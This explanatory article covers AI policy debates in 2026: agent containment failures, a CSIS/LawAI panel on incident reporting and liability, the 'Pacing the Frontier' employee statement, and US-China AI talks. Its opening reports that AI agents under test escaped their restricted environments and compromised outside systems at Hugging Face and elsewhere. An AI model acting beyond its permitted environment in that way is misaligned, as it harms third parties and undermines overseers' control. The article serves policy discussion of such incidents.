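Companies usually test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in restricted environments. A containment failure happens when an agent acts on systems or people outside that environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar incidents. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary of 24 August on how policymakers should respond, Mehta (2026) took the OpenAI case as evidence of deep flaws in the leading companies' cybersecurity and in AI regulation.

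On the same day, the Center and the nonprofit Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) held a two-hour event on the failures. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia gave the keynote, according to LawAI. Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's AI policy manager, presented the technical side of the incident, according to CSIS's announcement, *AI Agent Containment Failures*. Mehta moderated a panel with Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI and Matt Pearl of CSIS.

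CSIS later released the panel as a podcast episode, *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. The panel discussed the limits of current incident reporting, the shortage of technical talent in government, and who should be liable when an AI agent commits a crime. It also discussed liability safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal claims if they meet certain conditions. One argument for combining these with reporting rules is that a company has less reason to hide an incident if disclosing it will not automatically expose the company to a lawsuit. The danger is that the protection also covers careless companies.

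Mehta moderated the panel, so the panellists' answers are not evidence of what he thinks. Arnold, for example, had co-written an article for the website Lawfare called *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Mehta's views on reporting are clearer from his work with Caroli, where he supported it as a way to speed up responses and share information, with deadlines that might vary with the harm.

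Four days after the event, NPR interviewed Mehta about the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A judge had ruled that the Pentagon could not designate the company a "supply chain risk".

### Pacing the frontier

The failures came as people at AI companies were calling for ways to control the speed of development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 AI company employees, warned that automating AI research could advance capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

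The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, which is a more limited request than a demand to stop. They said the technical and governance tools for it did not yet exist. They did not simply ask their employers to go first because, they argued, competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down but each loses ground by doing so alone. One signatory added that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

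By September the idea had support from company leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers backed him, White reported on 14 September in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Policymakers' reactions were mixed. On 17 September Mehta published a commentary on the industry's growing support for pacing and whether it would change anything. The timing suggests he was responding to Amodei's essay and its reception as well as to the employees' statement.

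The international effort the signatories wanted depended heavily on China. In May, the Los Angeles Times had cited Mehta in a report on how fears of an AI breakthrough were pushing Washington and Beijing to talk. On 21 September, CSIS published a report on global AI governance by Mehta and Christopher Collins, three days before the state dinner at Trump's summit with Xi Jinping.

Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thought the meeting had failed on AI. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026), he warned that people might remember it as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. The following week, Mehta and Nicole Errera devoted part of a podcast episode to Trump's rejection of global governance at the United Nations.

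Talks between the US and China continued, however. *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, Brookings' notice for an event on 23 November, described the two countries as moving forward with a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency channel for communicating about incidents.
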